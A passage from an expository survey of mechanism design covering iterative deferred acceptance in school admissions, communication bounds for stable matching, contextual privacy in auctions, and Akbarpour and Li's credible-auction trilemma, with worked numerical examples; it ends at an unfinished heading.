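A full ranking of four schools contains six pairwise comparisons, so the direct mechanism collects 24 comparisons from the four applicants. A single pick reveals only that the applicant prefers the chosen school to each of the others on the menu, which is three comparisons for a menu of four. The table gives two sets of rankings and the number of comparisons each applicant reveals under iterative deferred acceptance.

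| Applicant | Ranking in the first case | Comparisons revealed | Ranking in the second case | Comparisons revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, X, Y, Z | 4 | W, X, Y, Z | 6 |
| 2 | W, Y, X, Z | 3 | X, Y, W, Z | 6 |
| 3 | X, W, Y, Z | 3 | Y, W, X, Z | 6 |
| 4 | X, Y, W, Z | 4 | W, X, Y, Z | 6 |
| Total | | 14 | | 24 |

In the first case, applicants 1 and 2 pick W, and applicants 3 and 4 pick X. School W keeps applicant 2 and X keeps applicant 3. Each school now holds its highest-priority applicant, so the menus for applicants 1 and 4 contain only Y and Z. Both applicants pick Y, which keeps applicant 4. Applicant 1 then has only Z left. The process takes three steps and reveals 14 comparisons.

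Part of the reduction comes from omitting schools that would reject the applicant from the menu. Mackenzie and Zhou describe a version of deferred acceptance in which the menu contains every school that has not yet rejected the applicant. Applicant 1 would then try X and Y before reaching Z, which would reveal her whole ranking, and the total would rise from 14 to 17. However, applicants can learn something about others' choices from the shorter menus, and this can affect whether truthful choice remains a dominant strategy.

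In the second case, the saving disappears. Applicants 1 and 4 both pick W, which keeps applicant 4. Applicant 1 moves to X and displaces applicant 2, who moves to Y and displaces applicant 3, who moves to W and displaces applicant 4. The chain passes through all four applicants twice before applicant 1 takes Z. By then, each applicant has chosen from menus of four, three and two, and has revealed all six comparisons. The final assignment is the same as in the first case, but reaching it takes ten steps.

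Other dynamic mechanisms never reduce how much participants report, whatever their preferences. Mackenzie and Zhou give the example of asking each participant for their favourite option, then their favourite among the rest, and so on until they have ranked every option, which is a direct mechanism spread over many questions.

With the same choice rule, how much participants reveal depends on how the operator asks. If four people choose from four objects in a fixed order, they reveal 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, six in all. Zhang describes a pick-an-object version of this serial dictatorship, in which everyone first picks from the full menu. The operator then confirms each participant's current pick in order of priority. After each confirmation, anyone further down who had picked the same object picks again from what remains. This version reveals between 12 and 20 comparisons.

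The number of comparisons revealed is only a rough guide to effort. A ranking of four schools contains six comparisons, but a person with consistent preferences can produce it by making at most five, because the sixth follows from the others. A full ranking of 25,686 options contains about 330 million comparisons and a first pick reveals 25,685, but an applicant still has to find her favourite in such a long list.

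### Reliable menus and the time they take

Asking for one choice at a time helps only if applicants can safely forget the options they have lost. Brazil's SISU system did not ensure this. Applicants chose one course on each of four days, and each evening the system published each course's cutoff, the lowest grade that would currently gain admission. Because applicants could switch freely and only the final day's choices counted, cutoffs could fall as well as rise. In the 2016 data, Bó and Hakimov found that more than 10% of the final cutoffs were lower than those applicants saw before making their last choice, so an applicant could have given up on a course that would have accepted her.

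Strong applicants could also exploit the system by occupying places on a course to push up its cutoff and scare off competitors, then leaving at the last moment so that a weaker friend could get in. A small group could be enough, since the median option had only five places. Bó and Hakimov quote a Chinese news report suggesting that high schools in Inner Mongolia, which used a similar system, organised their students to do this. Iterative deferred acceptance prevents it because applicants can change their pick only if they lose it. Cutoffs therefore never fall, and an option that has left an applicant's menu never comes back.

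However, dynamic mechanisms take more time than direct ones. Even if every university ranks applicants by the same grades, iterative deferred acceptance can take as many steps as there are universities. Mackenzie and Zhou warn of bottlenecks like those in the American market for clinical psychologists, where employers once made offers by telephone. *Time constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* lists time limits of 31 days for Germany's admissions system and 11 hours for Inner Mongolia's.

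Bó and Hakimov suggest a compromise in which applicants make single picks for a fixed number of steps and then rank the options they have left. Their model shows why a few steps may be enough for many applicants. Suppose all colleges use the same grades, each has room for 8% of applicants, and 20% of applicants at every grade level put the most popular college first. The applicants in the top 40% who put that college first are 8% of all applicants (20% of 40%), so they exactly fill it. Every other college has more than enough room for those in the top 40% who put it first. The top 40% therefore all get their first choice after a single pick, and nobody with lower grades can displace them. A single step can settle more applicants when they agree less about which college is best.

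### Applicants who are still finding out what they want

So far, the saving has been in how much people report about preferences they already have. This saving could matter more if people have to find out what they prefer, by visiting universities or reading about courses, because they could avoid researching options they will never be offered.

German university admissions provide evidence that applicants' preferences are still forming. In the system Bó and Hakimov describe, universities first send offers to applicants who have listed them as acceptable. Applicants can accept or reject these offers, and rejections can lead to new offers. A computer then assigns the remaining places using ranked lists of limited length. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, used this process as a natural experiment and found that applicants accepted early offers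 more often than later ones, although the early offers were not more desirable.

Applicants who knew their own preferences would have had no reason to favour an early offer, because offers did not expire quickly and applicants could hold one while waiting for something better. *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"* (Rosmer, 2024) describes the timing of offers as quasi-random, which makes the effect of early offers on acceptance harder to explain by differences between the applicants who received early and late offers. Grenet and colleagues favour the explanation that applicants discover their preferences gradually, and survey evidence supports it. Rosmer's reproduction of their main results, including the statistically significant effect of early offers, confirms the calculations but does not test this explanation.

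Direct mechanisms require applicants to know their full ranking before the process begins, and the finding casts doubt on whether they do. It is weaker evidence for pick-an-object mechanisms. A German applicant with an offer knows that she can have the place, so she has a good reason to look into it, whereas an applicant choosing from a menu may still lose whatever she picks. The finding also raises a difficulty for dynamic mechanisms. If the order of offers influences what people choose, the designer's decisions about timing can influence who ends up where.

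### How much any procedure has to ask

In the second four-school case, iterative deferred acceptance needed every comparison. A better series of questions might have needed fewer answers, but there is a limit to how few any procedure can need in the worst case. In *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication*, Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014) proved that when n women and n men each rank everyone on the other side, any procedure for finding a stable matching needs on the order of n² yes-or-no answers in the worst case, whatever the questions are about. The bound still holds if the procedure may choose questions at random, or if it only has to find a matching that shares most of its couples with a stable one.

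In the proof, Alice knows all the women's rankings and Bob knows all the men's. If they could find a stable matching with little communication, they could also solve a problem known to require a lot of it, in which each holds a subset of a large collection and they must determine whether the subsets have any element in common. Communication within each side isn't counted, so the bound covers only what passes between the two sides. In school admissions, where the operator already knows the priorities, this includes the menus it sends out as well as the answers it receives.

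Writing down all the rankings takes on the order of n² log n yes-or-no answers, so in the worst case no dynamic mechanism can reduce communication by more than a factor on the order of log n. Deferred acceptance does not achieve even that saving, and Gonczarowski and colleagues left open whether any procedure does. Typical markets may be far from the worst case, however. If everyone's ranking is random and independent, deferred acceptance takes only on the order of n log n proposals on average. With 1,000 people on each side, that is roughly 7,000, compared with almost a million in the worst case. The size of the saving therefore depends on the preferences in a given market, and a designer can't guarantee a large one in advance.

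The saving can also depend on how strong an incentive for honesty the designer requires. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) constructed an auction with two bidders and two groups of m items each. A mechanism with an ex-post equilibrium needs a number of bits (yes-or-no answers) proportional to m, whereas any mechanism with dominant strategies needs a number that grows roughly like 2ᵐ.

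In a simple version without payments, each bidder gets half of each group. For each group, Alice cares about only one way of splitting it in half. She values her favourite half of that split at 4, the other half at 1, and any other half at zero. For every split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at zero. The choice rule maximises the bidders' total value, so it divides each group along Alice's split, gives Bob the half he values and leaves Alice the other.

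With 20 items in each group, there are 92,378 ways to split a group in half. Bob needs one bit per split to report all his preferences, or 184,756 bits for both groups. If Alice first names her two splits, which takes 34 bits, Bob can answer with two more. Honesty is an ex-post equilibrium here because an honest Bob always takes the half he values, and Alice gains nothing by naming a split she doesn't care about.

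But honesty is not a dominant strategy for Alice. Bob could plan to give her the worse half of both groups if she names her true splits, for a total value of 2, but her favourite half of the first group if she names a false split for the second, for a total of 4. Against this odd plan, she does better by lying. Bob can reward the lie because he can use what she says about one group to decide what she gets from the other. If there were only one group, a false split would leave her with nothing she valued.

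Rubinstein and colleagues proved that any mechanism for this rule that uses much less communication than Bob's full report gives him an opportunity of this kind, so a designer who insists on dominant strategies can do little better than ask Bob for his full report at once. A slightly modified version of the auction extends the result to mechanisms with payments. The example is artificial and does not show that school admissions or ordinary auctions face the same problem.

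## The argument that the operator learns less

Participants may care more about what the operator does with their answers than about how many questions they answer. *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, by Andreas Haupt and Zoë Hitzig, cites an allegation about Google's second-price auctions for advertising space. In a January 2022 complaint, Texas and other plaintiffs alleged that Google induced advertisers to bid their true values, then secretly set a separate minimum price for each buyer "depending on what a buyer had bid in the past". An advertiser who bid 90 and paid 60 might then face a minimum of 85 in the next auction. The allegation is not a court's finding, but the worry makes sense whether or not it is true, because Vickrey's argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy applies only within a single second-price auction and doesn't cover a later auction whose minimum price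 depends on today's bid.

School admissions can raise a similar concern. A pupil with low priority at every popular school may be assigned to the same school however she ranks them, but the authority still receives her full ranking. In both cases the operator learns something it doesn't need to carry out the choice rule.

### Hiding what the winner would have paid

In the running example, with values of 90, 60 and 40, the ascending auction stops at 60, so it does not reveal that the winner would have paid 90. Haupt and Hitzig credit Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal (2020) with naming this property unconditional winner privacy. The privacy is unconditional because it does not rely on a trusted go-between or on a code that is hard to break.

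The losers do not get this protection. The operator needs the value of 60 to set the price, but it also learns that the lowest bidder's value is 40. Any other value below 60 would have given the same result.

### Learning only what changes the outcome

Contextual privacy extends the protection to every participant. Economists call a participant's private information their type, so bidders with values of 40 and 30 have different types. Haupt and Hitzig represent the operator's questions as a branching tree, which they call a protocol. At the start, every combination of types is possible. Each answer rules out some combinations, and the questions end once all the remaining ones lead to the same outcome.

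Write f for the choice rule, z for a point where the questions can end, and Θ(z) for the combinations still possible there. The protocol is contextually private if, for every participant i and any two different end points z and z′,

(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ∈ Θ(z) and (θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) ∈ Θ(z′) imply f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≠ f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ).

The operator may tell two of a participant's types apart only if they would lead to different outcomes when the others' types, θ₋ᵢ, are held fixed. The ascending auction violates this condition for the lowest bidder, since the operator can tell a value of 40 from a value of 30 even though both lead to the same outcome. It satisfies the condition for the bidder with value 60, because any other value would have changed the price or the winner. The outcome includes what other people get and pay, so it would differ if his value were 50, even though he would still get and pay nothing. Haupt and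 Hitzig also consider a stricter version, in which the difference must affect the participant's own result.

How much an operator can avoid learning also depends on the kinds of questions it can ask. Most of Haupt and Hitzig's results assume that the operator asks one person at a time about that person's own type, as an auctioneer might. Cryptography can in principle let the operator learn less, but Haupt and Hitzig note that it can be costly and that it reassures only people who understand how it protects them.

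Their introductory example has two participants and two objects, A and B. Each participant's type is the object they prefer. The choice rule gives each participant their favourite if the two favourites differ. If both prefer A, participant 1 gets it, and if both prefer B, participant 2 gets it.

| | Participant 2 prefers A | Participant 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 prefers A | 1 gets A, 2 gets B | 1 gets A, 2 gets B |
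| Participant 1 prefers B | 1 gets B, 2 gets A | 1 gets A, 2 gets B |

Suppose the operator asks participant 1 first. If she says A, the operator can stop, because the top row contains only one outcome. If she says B, the operator has to ask participant 2. If he also says B, participant 1 gets A, and she has revealed her preference unnecessarily, because given his answer, the outcome would have been the same if she had preferred A. Starting with participant 2 creates the same problem for him. If he says A and participant 1 then says A as well, his answer made no difference to the outcome.

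The Corners Lemma turns this example into a general test. Take any two participants and two types for each, and hold everyone else's type fixed. If three of the four combinations lead to one outcome and the fourth leads to another, no protocol in which the operator questions one person at a time is contextually private. To find the right outcome, the operator must separate the fourth combination from the rest. The first question that splits the four combinations goes to one of the two participants and separates her two types. But the other participant may have the type for which both of hers lead to the same outcome, in which case the operator did not need to tell them apart.

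The table also shows that the designer has little freedom with two participants. Efficiency determines the outcome in the two cells where their favourites differ, so the designer chooses only who wins the two ties. If a different participant wins each tie, three cells have the same outcome and the rule fails. If the same participant wins both, the rule is a serial dictatorship. The operator then asks only that participant, and every answer changes the outcome.

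### Which choice rules pass

Serial dictatorship is contextually private with any number of participants if the operator asks them in turn for their favourite among the objects left, because any different answer would have given the participant a different object. The same choice rule can fail to be contextually private if the operator asks different questions. In the pick-an-object version, everyone starts by picking from the full menu, so the last person in line reveals a favourite that cannot affect anything.

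The first-price auction passes if the operator runs it as a descending auction. Suppose the bidders have values of 90, 60 and 40, and the price falls until the bidder with the value of 90 calls at 60. Calling at 59 or 61 would have changed the price she pays, so the operator needs to know her exact bid. It never learns when the others would have called. Haupt and Hitzig prove in *Supplemental Appendix* that no protocol for the first-price rule reveals less, because the descending auction distinguishes only between combinations of bids that lead to different outcomes.

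Contextual privacy does not keep the winner's value secret in this auction. An operator who knows that bidders call at two thirds of their value can infer from a call at 60 that the winner's value is 90. Contextual privacy only prevents the operator from learning more than is needed to determine the outcome, and in a first-price auction the needed information includes the winner's exact bid, because she pays it. The ascending auction is not contextually private, but it does hide the winner's value. A bidder who fears a personalised minimum price next time might reasonably prefer the ascending auction.

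The second-price rule fails, for example, if one bidder has value 90 and each of the other two has value 40 or 60. The price is 40 if both have value 40, and otherwise it is 60. Three of the four combinations lead to one outcome and the fourth to another, so the Corners Lemma applies. If both have value 60, the first to reveal it did so unnecessarily, because the other's value alone would have set the same price. Haupt and Hitzig show that with three bidders and nine possible values, some violations are unavoidable even if no two bidders can have the same value.

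Exchange without money fails in the same way. Suppose two people each own an object, and each may prefer their own or the other's. Individual rationality requires that nobody ends up with something worse than what they brought, so they swap only if both want to. Efficiency requires the swap when both do. Again, three of the four combinations of preferences lead to one outcome, where both keep their objects, and the fourth leads to a swap. Every efficient and individually rational exchange rule therefore fails, including top trading cycles.

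Deferred acceptance produces the same pattern if one school gives priority to the first applicant and the other gives priority to the second. Each applicant gets the school where they have priority unless both prefer the other school. *Contextual Privacy* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2022) lists both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles among the rules that fail.

Their result for matching covers every stable rule, provided there are at least two applicants, at least two schools and exactly as many places as applicants. It also assumes that applicants' priority scores are private information, as they may be when colleges admit students on test results. The proof uses two applicants and two schools, A and B, with one place each:

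| | Preferred school | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1, first type | A | 4 | 1 |
| Applicant 1, second type | B | 2 | 3 |
| Applicant 2, first type | B | 1 | 4 |
| Applicant 2, second type | A | 3 | 2 |

If both have their first type, they want different schools and get them. If only one has their first type, both want the same school, and the applicant with a score of 4 gets it. In all three cases applicant 1 goes to A and applicant 2 to B. If both have their second type, each wants the school where they have the higher score, so the only stable matching sends applicant 1 to B and applicant 2 to A.

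The result depends partly on the assumption about scores. If everyone already knew that applicant 1 had priority at A and applicant 2 at B, the operator could send them there without asking anything. That matching would always be stable, though the applicants couldn't swap when both wanted to. The result is therefore weaker for systems in which the authority already holds the priorities, although deferred acceptance itself still fails there.

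Voting fails too, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. If there are two candidates and three voters all favour the same one, changing any one vote would not change the result, but changing any two would.

Some of these failures disappear if the operator can ask about a group without learning who gave which answer. In the second-price auction, it could ask whether at least two bidders have values above 50, then 51, and so on. The first no comes at 60, so the price is 60. The operator then only needs to find out who will buy at that price. It learns that one of the losers has value 60, but not which one. Haupt and Hitzig find that such questions make the second-price rule contextually private, but not deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. Someone must still collect the answers and report only the total, which an ordinary auctioneer cannot do without seeing each bidder's answer.

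### Choosing whose information to protect

So many rules fail that a pass-or-fail test gives designers little guidance, so the later versions of *Contextually Private Mechanisms* also compare the protocols that fail. A violation consists of a participant and a combination of types at which the operator learns something superfluous about that participant. One protocol is better than another if its violations are a strict subset of the other's. A protocol is maximally contextually private if no other protocol for the same choice rule is better in this sense.

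Violations arise when participants are jointly but not singly pivotal, meaning that changing all their types would alter the outcome but changing any one of them would not. If three bidders have values of 90, 60 and 60, the two lower bidders are jointly pivotal. The price would fall from 60 to 40 if both had values of 40, but would stay at 60 if only one did. Haupt and Hitzig prove that, in that case, an operator that asks one person at a time must violate the privacy of at least one member of the group. The designer can only choose which member, by setting the order of questions. An operator that already knows everything relevant about the others can ask the last person for exactly what it still needs.

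Haupt and Hitzig show that, for auctions and some voting rules, every protocol has an equivalent with the same violations in which the operator asks each participant whether their type is above some threshold, and the thresholds for that participant either only rise or only fall. The designer therefore only has to choose where each participant's questions start and in what order to ask people.

One protocol derived this way is the ascending-join auction. It works like an ordinary ascending auction, except that the operator keeps only two bidders active at a time and asks the others nothing until one of the two drops out. Suppose values are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and three bidders have values of 90, 60 and 40. They are placed in that fixed order, which also breaks ties.

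1. The operator asks the 60 bidder whether his value is above 1, and then asks the 90 bidder the same. Both say yes. It repeats the question with 2, then 3, and so on. It asks the 40 bidder nothing.
2. At 60, the 60 bidder says no.
3. The operator now turns to the 40 bidder for the first time and asks whether his value is above 60. He says no. Nobody is left to compete with the 90 bidder, who gets the item for 60.

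The lowest bidder has revealed only that his value is no higher than 60. The operator needed to know this, because a higher value would have raised the price. In the ordinary ascending auction, this bidder would have dropped out at 40 and revealed his exact value. The winner has the same privacy in both auctions, since the operator learns only that she would pay at least 60.

The lowest bidder has this protection only because he is last in line. If he were first or second, he would be active from the start and would drop out at 40, before the last bidder joined. In a random order, he would therefore be protected one time in three. The winner's value stays hidden in any order.

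The extra privacy does not make the auction harder to play. Haupt and Hitzig show that the ascending-join auction is a personal-clock auction, so it is obviously strategy-proof as well as maximally contextually private. The December 2025 revision of their paper extends the protocol to auctions of several identical items. *Private From Whom?* (2025), which also considers what other bidders learn, places both ascending formats, but not the sealed auction, among the protocols that offer the best available privacy for the second-price rule.

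Haupt and Hitzig's other new protocol, the overdescending-join auction, gives priority to the losers' privacy. The questions start at 100 and move down until the operator has found the second-highest value. In the running example, the lowest bidder reveals only that his value is below 60, whatever the order of the bidders. The 90 bidder reveals her exact value unless she is last in line. In that case, the operator's first question to her is about 60, and by then it has already found the price.

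Neither protocol improves on the other, because each has violations that the other avoids. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that protecting losers may matter more in repeated auctions such as Google's, and protecting winners in cases such as the 2017 spectrum auction.

Incentives also differ between the two. Haupt and Hitzig prove that truthful answers are dominant in the overdescending-join auction, but their argument holds the rivals' answers fixed. Suppose the rivals can see when the bidder with a value of 90 first says yes. One of them could plan to claim a value of 85 if she says yes at 90, but to claim nothing if she waits until 89. She would then do better by waiting, as in Wang and Zheng's example, so truthful play would be only an ex-post equilibrium.

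### Measuring how much bidders reveal

Contextual privacy depends on whether the operator learns anything superfluous, not on how much. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a person's value is exactly 100. Asking only that question is best. Asking first whether the value is exactly 1 violates contextual privacy, and so does asking for the exact value. Haupt and Hitzig note that their comparison treats these two violations as equal, although asking for the exact value reveals more.

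Liu and Bagh (2019), in *Preserving Bidder Privacy in Assignment Auctions*, measure the amount. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For something that can take the values x with probabilities P(x), it is

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

The information a bidder reveals is the operator's uncertainty about the bidder's values before the auction minus its uncertainty afterwards. If all possible values were equally likely beforehand and a share p of them remains possible, the bidder has revealed −log₂ p bits. An answer that rules out half the possibilities reveals one bit, and an answer the operator could have predicted reveals nothing.

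The table applies this measure to the running example. We assume that the operator initially considers every whole number from 1 to 100 equally likely to be a given bidder's value. For the descending auction, we also assume the operator knows that bidders call when the price falls to two thirds of their value.

| Auction | Learned about the 90 bidder | About the 60 bidder | About the 40 bidder | Total bits |
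|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Exactly 90 | Exactly 60 | Exactly 40 | 19.9 |
| Ascending | At least 60 | Exactly 60 | Exactly 40 | 14.6 |
| Ascending-join, 40 bidder last | At least 60 | Exactly 60 | At most 60 | 8.7 |
| Descending first-price | Exactly 90 | Below 90 | Below 90 | 7.0 |

The descending auction reveals the least information in total, but it exposes the winner's valuation, which the other dynamic auctions hide. Liu and Bagh acknowledge that they measure the quantity of information and not its value to whoever receives it. Haupt and Hitzig object to such measures because they treat all information alike. Unlike contextual privacy, the total also depends on what the operator believed beforehand. But a single number makes it possible to compare any two mechanisms, including those that contextual privacy cannot rank.

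Liu and Bagh also designed an auction to reduce this number when a seller has several different items and each bidder wants only one. Each bidder starts by naming one favourite at the opening prices. If several name the same item, its price rises until one of them would be just as happy with something else, and that bidder names a single alternative. The prices of other items start rising too when bidders are indifferent between them and an item that too many people want. The auction ends when no item has more than one bidder.

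Suppose two bidders each want one of two items, X and Y. The first values X at 9 and Y at 5, and the second values X at 8 and Y at 6. Both bid for X at first. When its price reaches 2, the second bidder would gain 6 from either item and switches to Y. The first bidder gets X for 2, and the second gets Y for nothing. The operator has learned that the second bidder values X at exactly 2 more than Y and that the first values X at least 2 more than Y, but not that anyone would have paid 9 for X. The direct mechanism with the same outcome collects all four values.

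Sincere bidding is an ex-post equilibrium in this auction. If the opening prices equal the lowest amounts the seller would accept, the items go to the bidders who together value them most, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others.

Liu and Bagh simulated honest bidders whose values for each item were independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. They compared their auction with the direct mechanism and with an earlier ascending auction by Demange and colleagues, in which bidders must list every item they like equally well at the current prices. The table gives the average number of bits revealed in four of the cases.

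| Bidders | Items | Direct mechanism | Earlier ascending auction | Liu and Bagh's auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| 11 | 10 | 440 | 114 | 101 |
| 21 | 20 | 1,680 | 293 | 241 |
| 21 | 11 | 924 | 277 | 231 |

Most of the reduction in what the operator learns comes simply from asking bidders in steps. With 21 bidders and 20 items, both ascending auctions reveal less than a fifth of what the direct mechanism does. The advantage shrinks when items are scarcer, because bidders compete harder and must reveal more before the auction can end. With 11 items for 21 bidders, Liu and Bagh's auction reveals a quarter of what the direct mechanism does.

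Their own refinement adds a smaller saving, between about 6% and 18% in these simulations, and it depends on ties, where a bidder is indifferent between items. In a further test with nine bidders and five items, it saved about 17% when each value could be one of four numbers. With 256 possible values, bidders were rarely indifferent and had little to leave out, so the saving was only about 3% and no longer statistically significant. The simulated bidders always answered honestly, so the figures measure what the rules require people to reveal, not how real bidders would respond to greater privacy.

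### Collecting sealed reports and opening only some

The privacy argument supports limiting what the operator looks at, but this doesn't require asking participants in steps. Haupt and Hitzig point out that their protocols can also describe how an operator opens information participants have already submitted. Each bidder could seal the answer to "Is your value above 1?" in one envelope, the answer for 2 in another, and so on up to 99. The operator would open only the envelopes needed to run the ascending-join auction, in that auction's order, and return the rest unopened. The bidder with a value of 40 would get back every envelope except the one for 60. In a digital version, tamper-evident software could record which entries the operator had read.

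Participants then face the same incentives as in a direct mechanism, because they commit before anything is revealed, so rivals cannot react to it. The method could even protect the overdescending-join auction from a rival who bases his claim on when the 90 bidder first says yes.

Sealing the answers in envelopes requires trust that the operator cannot open one unnoticed. It also gives up the other advantages of asking in steps. Participants have to work out their whole report, including the parts nobody will read. A bidder who seals all her answers at once also needs the same contingent reasoning as in any sealed second-price auction to see that answering honestly is safe.

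## The argument that the auctioneer cannot profit from cheating

Sealed bids protect bidders poorly if the auctioneer can lie about them. Li's theorem on bilateral commitments shows that a bidder in an ascending auction can safely bid truthfully even if the auctioneer has invented every rival. The theorem doesn't settle whether the auctioneer would want to invent them. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) address that question by treating the auctioneer as a player who follows the rules only if he can't earn more by breaking them unnoticed.

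### Departures that no single bidder can detect

As in Li's theorem, the auctioneer deals with each bidder separately, as if by telephone, and promises to run a certain mechanism. A bidder observes only her own conversation with him, whether she wins, and what she pays.

Write S₀ for following the rules, Ŝ₀ for some other way of running the auction, and oᵢ for everything that bidder i observes. The departure Ŝ₀ is safe if, for every bidder i and every combination of values (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), there are values θ̂₋ᵢ that the others might have had for which

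oᵢ(Ŝ₀, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = oᵢ(S₀, θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ).

A departure from the rules is safe if every bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could also have occurred if the auctioneer had followed the rules. The explanations for different bidders may contradict each other. A mechanism is credible if, when bidders play their equilibrium strategies, no safe departure earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

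The sealed second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can gain 29 through a safe departure, the trick Vickrey warned about, by entering a false bid of 89. The price the winner pays has an innocent explanation, that somebody else bid 89, and the losers see only that they lost and paid nothing. The auctioneer takes no risk, because he has already read the winning bid of 90.

A first-price auctioneer cannot profit from cheating without being caught. In the running example, the bids are 60, 40 and about 27, and the winner knows she must pay exactly 60. The auctioneer could tell her she had lost without being caught, but then he would have to sell for 40 or less, or keep the item.

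An auctioneer can also lie before the auction ends. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who takes a 10% commission. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it on, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the seller asks for 60, the middleman can quote the buyer 80, report a sale at 60 and keep the difference. The buyer and the seller each see only what they could have seen in an honest sale.

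Akbarpour and Li's evidence of real cheating is anecdotal. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot of a second-price sale. A trade newsletter alleged that online advertising platforms raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out "chandelier bids" that nobody has made.

The obvious remedies for cheating have limits. Vickrey suggested a neutral third party, but auction houses usually take a share of the price, so they gain from raising it. Reputation does little to deter lies that customers cannot see, although bidders in frequently repeated online auctions might notice a statistical pattern. Akbarpour and Li show that letting bidders share what they observe can only make cheating harder. But if even one bidder in a second-price auction keeps her bid secret from the others, the auctioneer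 can still profit by lying about it. Such secrecy is common, because bidders want to hide their values from competitors and auctioneers want to prevent collusion.

### Why inventing bids does not pay in an ascending auction

In an ascending auction by telephone, the auctioneer can cheat by pretending that somebody is still bidding after the last real rival has quit. But he doesn't know how much further the remaining bidder will go.

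Suppose the bidders' values are independent and uniform from 0 to 100, and the price starts at a reserve of 50, below which the auctioneer will not sell. The last rival quits at 60, so the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. If the auctioneer stops, he earns 60. If he invents bids until the price reaches 70, the remaining bidder quits before then with probability 1/4. The auctioneer then earns nothing, because under the announced rules nobody who has quit can win, including the rival who quit at 60. With probability 3/4 the auctioneer earns 70, so inventing bids earns him 52.5 on average.

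Smaller lies lose money too. If the auctioneer pushes the price to p, it earns p(100 − p)/40 on average, which is about 59.5 at a price of 61 and falls as p rises. Raising the price from p to p + 1 loses the sale with a probability of about 1/(100 − p), and a lost sale costs p. The expected cost, p/(100 − p), exceeds the gain of 1 whenever p is above 50.

If the last rival quits below 50, the auctioneer would earn more on average by cheating than by stopping. For example, if there were no reserve and the last rival quit at 30, stopping would earn 30. Inventing bids up to 50 would succeed with probability 50/70 and earn about 35.7 on average. The ascending auction is therefore credible only with the right reserve.

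Fifty is also the reserve a seller would choose at the outset to maximise average revenue, and Akbarpour and Li's general proof depends on this.

1. Truthful bidding is best for each bidder whatever safe departure the auctioneer makes, because the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof.
2. If some safe departure earned more, the auctioneer could therefore announce it openly as his rules, and the bidders would behave as before.
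3. He would then have an honest auction that earned more than the optimal one, which is impossible.

The argument depends on the auctioneer not knowing the remaining bidder's value. In the running example that value is 90, and an auctioneer who knew this would push the price to 89. He doesn't find out, because while bidders are still competing, a bidder gives the same answer for every value with which she might still win. Akbarpour and Li note that this property is closely related to unconditional winner privacy, so the same feature hides the winner's value from the auctioneer and removes his reason to cheat her.

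### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li call an auction optimal if it earns the highest average revenue possible when bidders play an equilibrium and are free not to take part. An auction is static if each bidder answers exactly one question without knowing anything about the others' answers. The trilemma is that an optimal auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three.

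| Auction, with the optimal reserve | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these formats is the only optimal auction with its pair of properties. For the ascending auction, this result also assumes that ties are broken in a fixed order, and it excludes auctions that make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer in more steps than necessary. The descending auction is also credible, because a bidder who calls out must get the item at the current price, but it is neither static nor strategy-proof.

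The result rests on several assumptions. Bidders know their own values, which are independent and come from the same distribution. The distribution is regular, which means that

x − (1 − F(x))/f(x)

rises with x, where F(x) is the probability of a value no higher than x and f(x) is the density at x. For values uniform from 0 to 100 this expression is 2x − 100, which reaches zero at the optimal reserve of 50. Only the winner pays, the auctioneer wants revenue, and he communicates with bidders in private, so there are no public bids.

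Some of these assumptions matter less than others. If bidders' values come from different distributions, an ascending auction can still be optimal, strategy-proof and credible, but prices rise at different speeds for different bidders, so one bidder might have to offer 100 to beat another's 50. If losers may also have to pay, more static auctions are credible, including some in which everyone pays their bid.

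The three properties conflict because of how they restrict a winning bidder's payment. In a credible static auction, her payment can depend only on her own bid. If a bid of 90 could win at either 40 or 60, depending on the rivals' bids, the auctioneer would always charge 60. In a strategy-proof static auction, her payment can't depend on her own bid. If winning with a bid of 90 cost more than winning with a bid of 80 against the same rival bids, she would bid 80. An auction with all three properties would therefore have to charge her the same price whenever she won.

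*Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, states this conflict for any auction in which only winners pay and some bidder might win at two different positive prices. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the auction maximising revenue. A posted price avoids it but earns less. With three bidders and values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the best single price is about 63 and earns about 47 on average, while an optimal auction earns about 53.

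Asking in steps resolves the conflict because a bidder can learn about her rivals before she commits. Akbarpour and Li prove that in any credible auction, a bidder who might win without answering again must already know what she will pay. In a first-price auction she names the price herself, and in an ascending auction she agrees to pay 60 only after the auctioneer has told her that a lower price is not enough.

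The two credible formats offer different guarantees. In a first-price auction, honesty is best for the auctioneer however the bidders behave. In an ascending auction, honesty is best for each bidder, however the other bidders behave and whatever safe departure from the rules the auctioneer makes. But the auctioneer would gain by inventing bids in an ascending auction if he knew that the last bidder would stay in until 100. The 2018 version shows that, apart from a few extreme cases, no optimal auction can offer both guarantees.

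### Sellers with a private reserve

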